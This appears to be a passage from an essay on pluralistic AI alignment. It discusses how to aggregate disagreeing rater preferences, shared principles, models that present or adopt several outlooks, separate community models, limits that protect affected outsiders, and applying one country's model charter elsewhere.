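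The result can also depend on which drafts raters see. Suppose a program adds five slightly clumsier copies of Y to the pool, and every rater prefers the original Y to each copy. X still has a score of 0.85, because 85% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But Y's score rises from 0.15 to about 0.86, because it wins every comparison with the copies. Y now ranks first, although 85% of raters still prefer X to Y. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so this could happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but developers have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

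The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and find information about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students, slightly annoying. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users gain a little, while some poorer students lose advice they need on paying for college. No method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons that record only which answer each person prefers, however many there are.

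According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't show whether people are indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two are enough. An open project could therefore make its ratings more useful just by recording which ones came from the same anonymous person.

Giving strong feelings more weight gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters whose honest scores for an answer are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first rater says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 she wanted. Using the middle score would remove this incentive, since it is 6 either way, but it would also ignore how far below 6 her score is.

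Some evidence from real training suggests that disagreement is worth keeping. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on only the majority rating for each answer. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since each answer had about three raters. The experiment measured toxicity, scored mainly by GPT-4o mini, but did not measure whether raters in the minority got answers they liked.

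### Principles people can accept for different reasons

Developers could look for common ground instead of counting votes. Gabriel takes this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus. People can agree on a principle for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she believes life is sacred, and another because rights have done a lot to reduce suffering. Gabriel points to justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If a model followed principles with such wide support, few people could complain that it had forced somebody else's morality on them.

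The main problem is that people may agree on a word but not on what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially in how they interpreted them. Both groups of health workers might sincerely endorse honesty, but group B might call X dishonest while group A calls it tactful. Human rights have a similar problem. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but that doesn't help anyone word a message. A right to health care would give developers more guidance, but it has less support around the world.

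Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone behind the veil has an 85% chance of ending up in group A. Majority rule gives her the best chance of getting her answer, but even odds for X and Y ensure that she has some chance whichever group she joins. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would lean towards helping those worst off, but whether they would depends on how much risk they would accept.

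Shared principles therefore seem better at ruling out terrible answers than at choosing between two acceptable ones.

### A model that shows or follows several outlooks

One model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to include several outlooks. The model can show all the reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), take on a particular outlook when asked (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as a given population would (distributional pluralism).

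**Showing several answers** would mean offering the health worker both X and Y and letting her choose. This suits questions without a single right answer, but not the question of dose. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, meaning those that people can verify or that almost everyone accepts.

Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the threshold for including an answer is support from 10% of people, the health worker sees Y, but at 20% Y is left out and she may think everyone agrees on X. A very low threshold could put a fringe theory about vaccines beside the medical evidence as if they were equally credible. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has, though they note that models at the time struggled to do this. Longer answers would also give the health worker more to search through.

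Small open projects can build this kind of model. Stammbach and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 100,000 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament, then asked it to answer as a member of each main party. Asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT agreed in similar words whichever party it was supposed to represent. The fine-tuned model's answers differed by party, and people preferred them in about 60% of comparisons overall. A second model could then summarise the parties' views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several outlooks, which would be cheaper to run.

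Ordinary models may need such training. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7% of the answers fully recognised and handled the difficulty. The test was a small demonstration, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often users meet the problem.

**Matching a population** is useful for tasks such as predicting survey answers, but it makes less sense for advice. The health worker could get a warm message on Monday and a blunt one on Tuesday, for no reason she could see. If 5% of a population trusted a dangerous remedy, one answer in 20 would recommend it unless the developers screened it out. The developers would also have to choose which population to match, and a view held by 15% of people nationally might have 60% support in her district.

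**Following the user's outlook** is the only rule in the table that satisfies everyone, but it requires information about who is asking. The simplest way to provide it is a setting that lets each health worker choose frank or warm messages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats adapting a model to a culture and adapting it to an individual as forms of the same approach.

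Guessing works less well than asking. Suppose the app guesses each user's group from their writing and is right 90% of the time for both groups. It would correctly give Y to 13.5% of all users and wrongly give it to another 8.5%, so nearly four in ten of the people who got Y would have wanted X. Guesses based on religion or ethnicity also risk stereotyping people, as Sorensen and colleagues warn. Even accurate personalisation can narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already think, which is why Halpern and colleagues mention calls to limit it.

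A model can't adapt to each group when one answer affects everyone. If the charity prints a single poster for every clinic wall, the wording can't suit both groups. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government wanting one system for all its citizens. The message about the double dose raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the app can't suit both the health worker who sends it and the mother who reads it if they want opposite things.

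### A separate model for each community

Communities that disagree could each have their own model, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. Open weights make this possible because each community can adapt the same original. A community's own model might also suit its members better than one based on an average of everyone's preferences. Bao and colleagues say averaging may leave a model "well-aligned to no one in particular".

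But communities also disagree internally. Suppose the 100 health workers are divided equally among ten clinics, with one or two members of group B in each. If every clinic votes on its own model, all ten choose X, and group B is no better off. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could collect people's views and then group those who agree. That would give group B a model, but its members might have no organisation or budget to maintain it.

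Giving each group its own model can also divide people unnecessarily, and Conitzer and colleagues worry that separate AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. For something as small as the tone of a message, a setting in one shared model would be cheaper than a second model and would let people change their minds.

### When a community wants to harm outsiders

The table counts only users, so it leaves out people who don't use a model but are affected by it, such as those depicted in its images.

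Suppose 1,000 people adapt an image model to make pornography of a woman who hasn't agreed to it. The model does what its community intends, and by the table's measure it satisfies 100% of its users. Counting the woman's wishes too would hardly help her, because she would lose a vote by 1,000 to one, and a model that reflected all 1,001 people's wishes in proportion would refuse only about one request in 1,000. A community's intentions therefore can't be the final standard for a model, even if everyone in it agrees.

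Members of a community often disagree. In the face-swapping project that Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied, the leaders issued a public statement against unethical uses, but one of them tolerated pornographic uses. Anyone who wanted to follow "the community's intentions" would have to choose between the statement, what that leader tolerated and what some users were doing.

Deciding which outsiders' claims should limit a community is harder. Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders as people whose welfare, rights or responsibilities are materially affected by a system's decision. This includes the woman in the images, but it could also include a company that loses customers to a free model, and that company shouldn't be able to forbid the model. As with the all-affected principle, being affected can give someone a claim to be heard without a veto.

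Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to do as they wish unless it harms someone else. He also points out that people have preferences about how others live, and that automatically counting these preferences could restrict others' freedom. A neighbour who is disgusted by someone's private fiction has such a preference. The woman's claim is much stronger because it concerns sexual images of her body and face, made without her consent.

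On this view, a religious community could have a model that answers members' questions about marriage from its own teachings, even if outsiders dislike the answers. But the community could not fairly train the model to help relatives track down a daughter who has left. The PRISM participant who wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent should also have been able to, since the rehearsal put nobody at risk.

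In the case of the double dose, even if all 100 health workers wanted X, the mother would still need to know about the mistake and the symptoms to watch for, because she can't protect her child otherwise. The health workers can reasonably decide how warm the message should be, but not whether it mentions the danger.

Core developers can build such a limit into the version they release and refuse to help people get round it. They can't stop someone with the weights from removing it, so deployers and the law also have to help enforce the limit.

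### Using another country's charter

A charter can be reasonable in the country that wrote it but fit poorly elsewhere. Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society's members endorse, because people then live under principles they have accepted. That argument supports using the Swiss charter in Switzerland, to the extent that the survey shows residents endorse it. It doesn't support using the charter for someone in Southeast Asia whose model is adapted from Apertus. That person may get a model that prefers gradual change because people in another country value it.

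Gabriel gives three reasons why national principles aren't enough. First, some societies widely support practices that oppress people, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, decent societies come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. Third, advanced AI may be hard to divide along national borders. He compares it to the internet, whose original design still matters everywhere even though governments have made local changes. Open weights fit the comparison because whatever the first developers trained into them goes wherever people download them.

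A worldwide majority vote on the charter would let the most populous countries decide for everyone else. It might be better to divide the charter into two parts. A short part would protect people everywhere from serious harm, and the other would contain national preferences, labelled as such, which downstream developers could replace.

People who can only write instructions for a model may find it hard to replace that part of the charter, since instructions did little to shift the models that Liu and colleagues trained to take a side. If Apertus behaves similarly, a charity abroad might struggle to remove a firmly trained preference for consensus or slow change.
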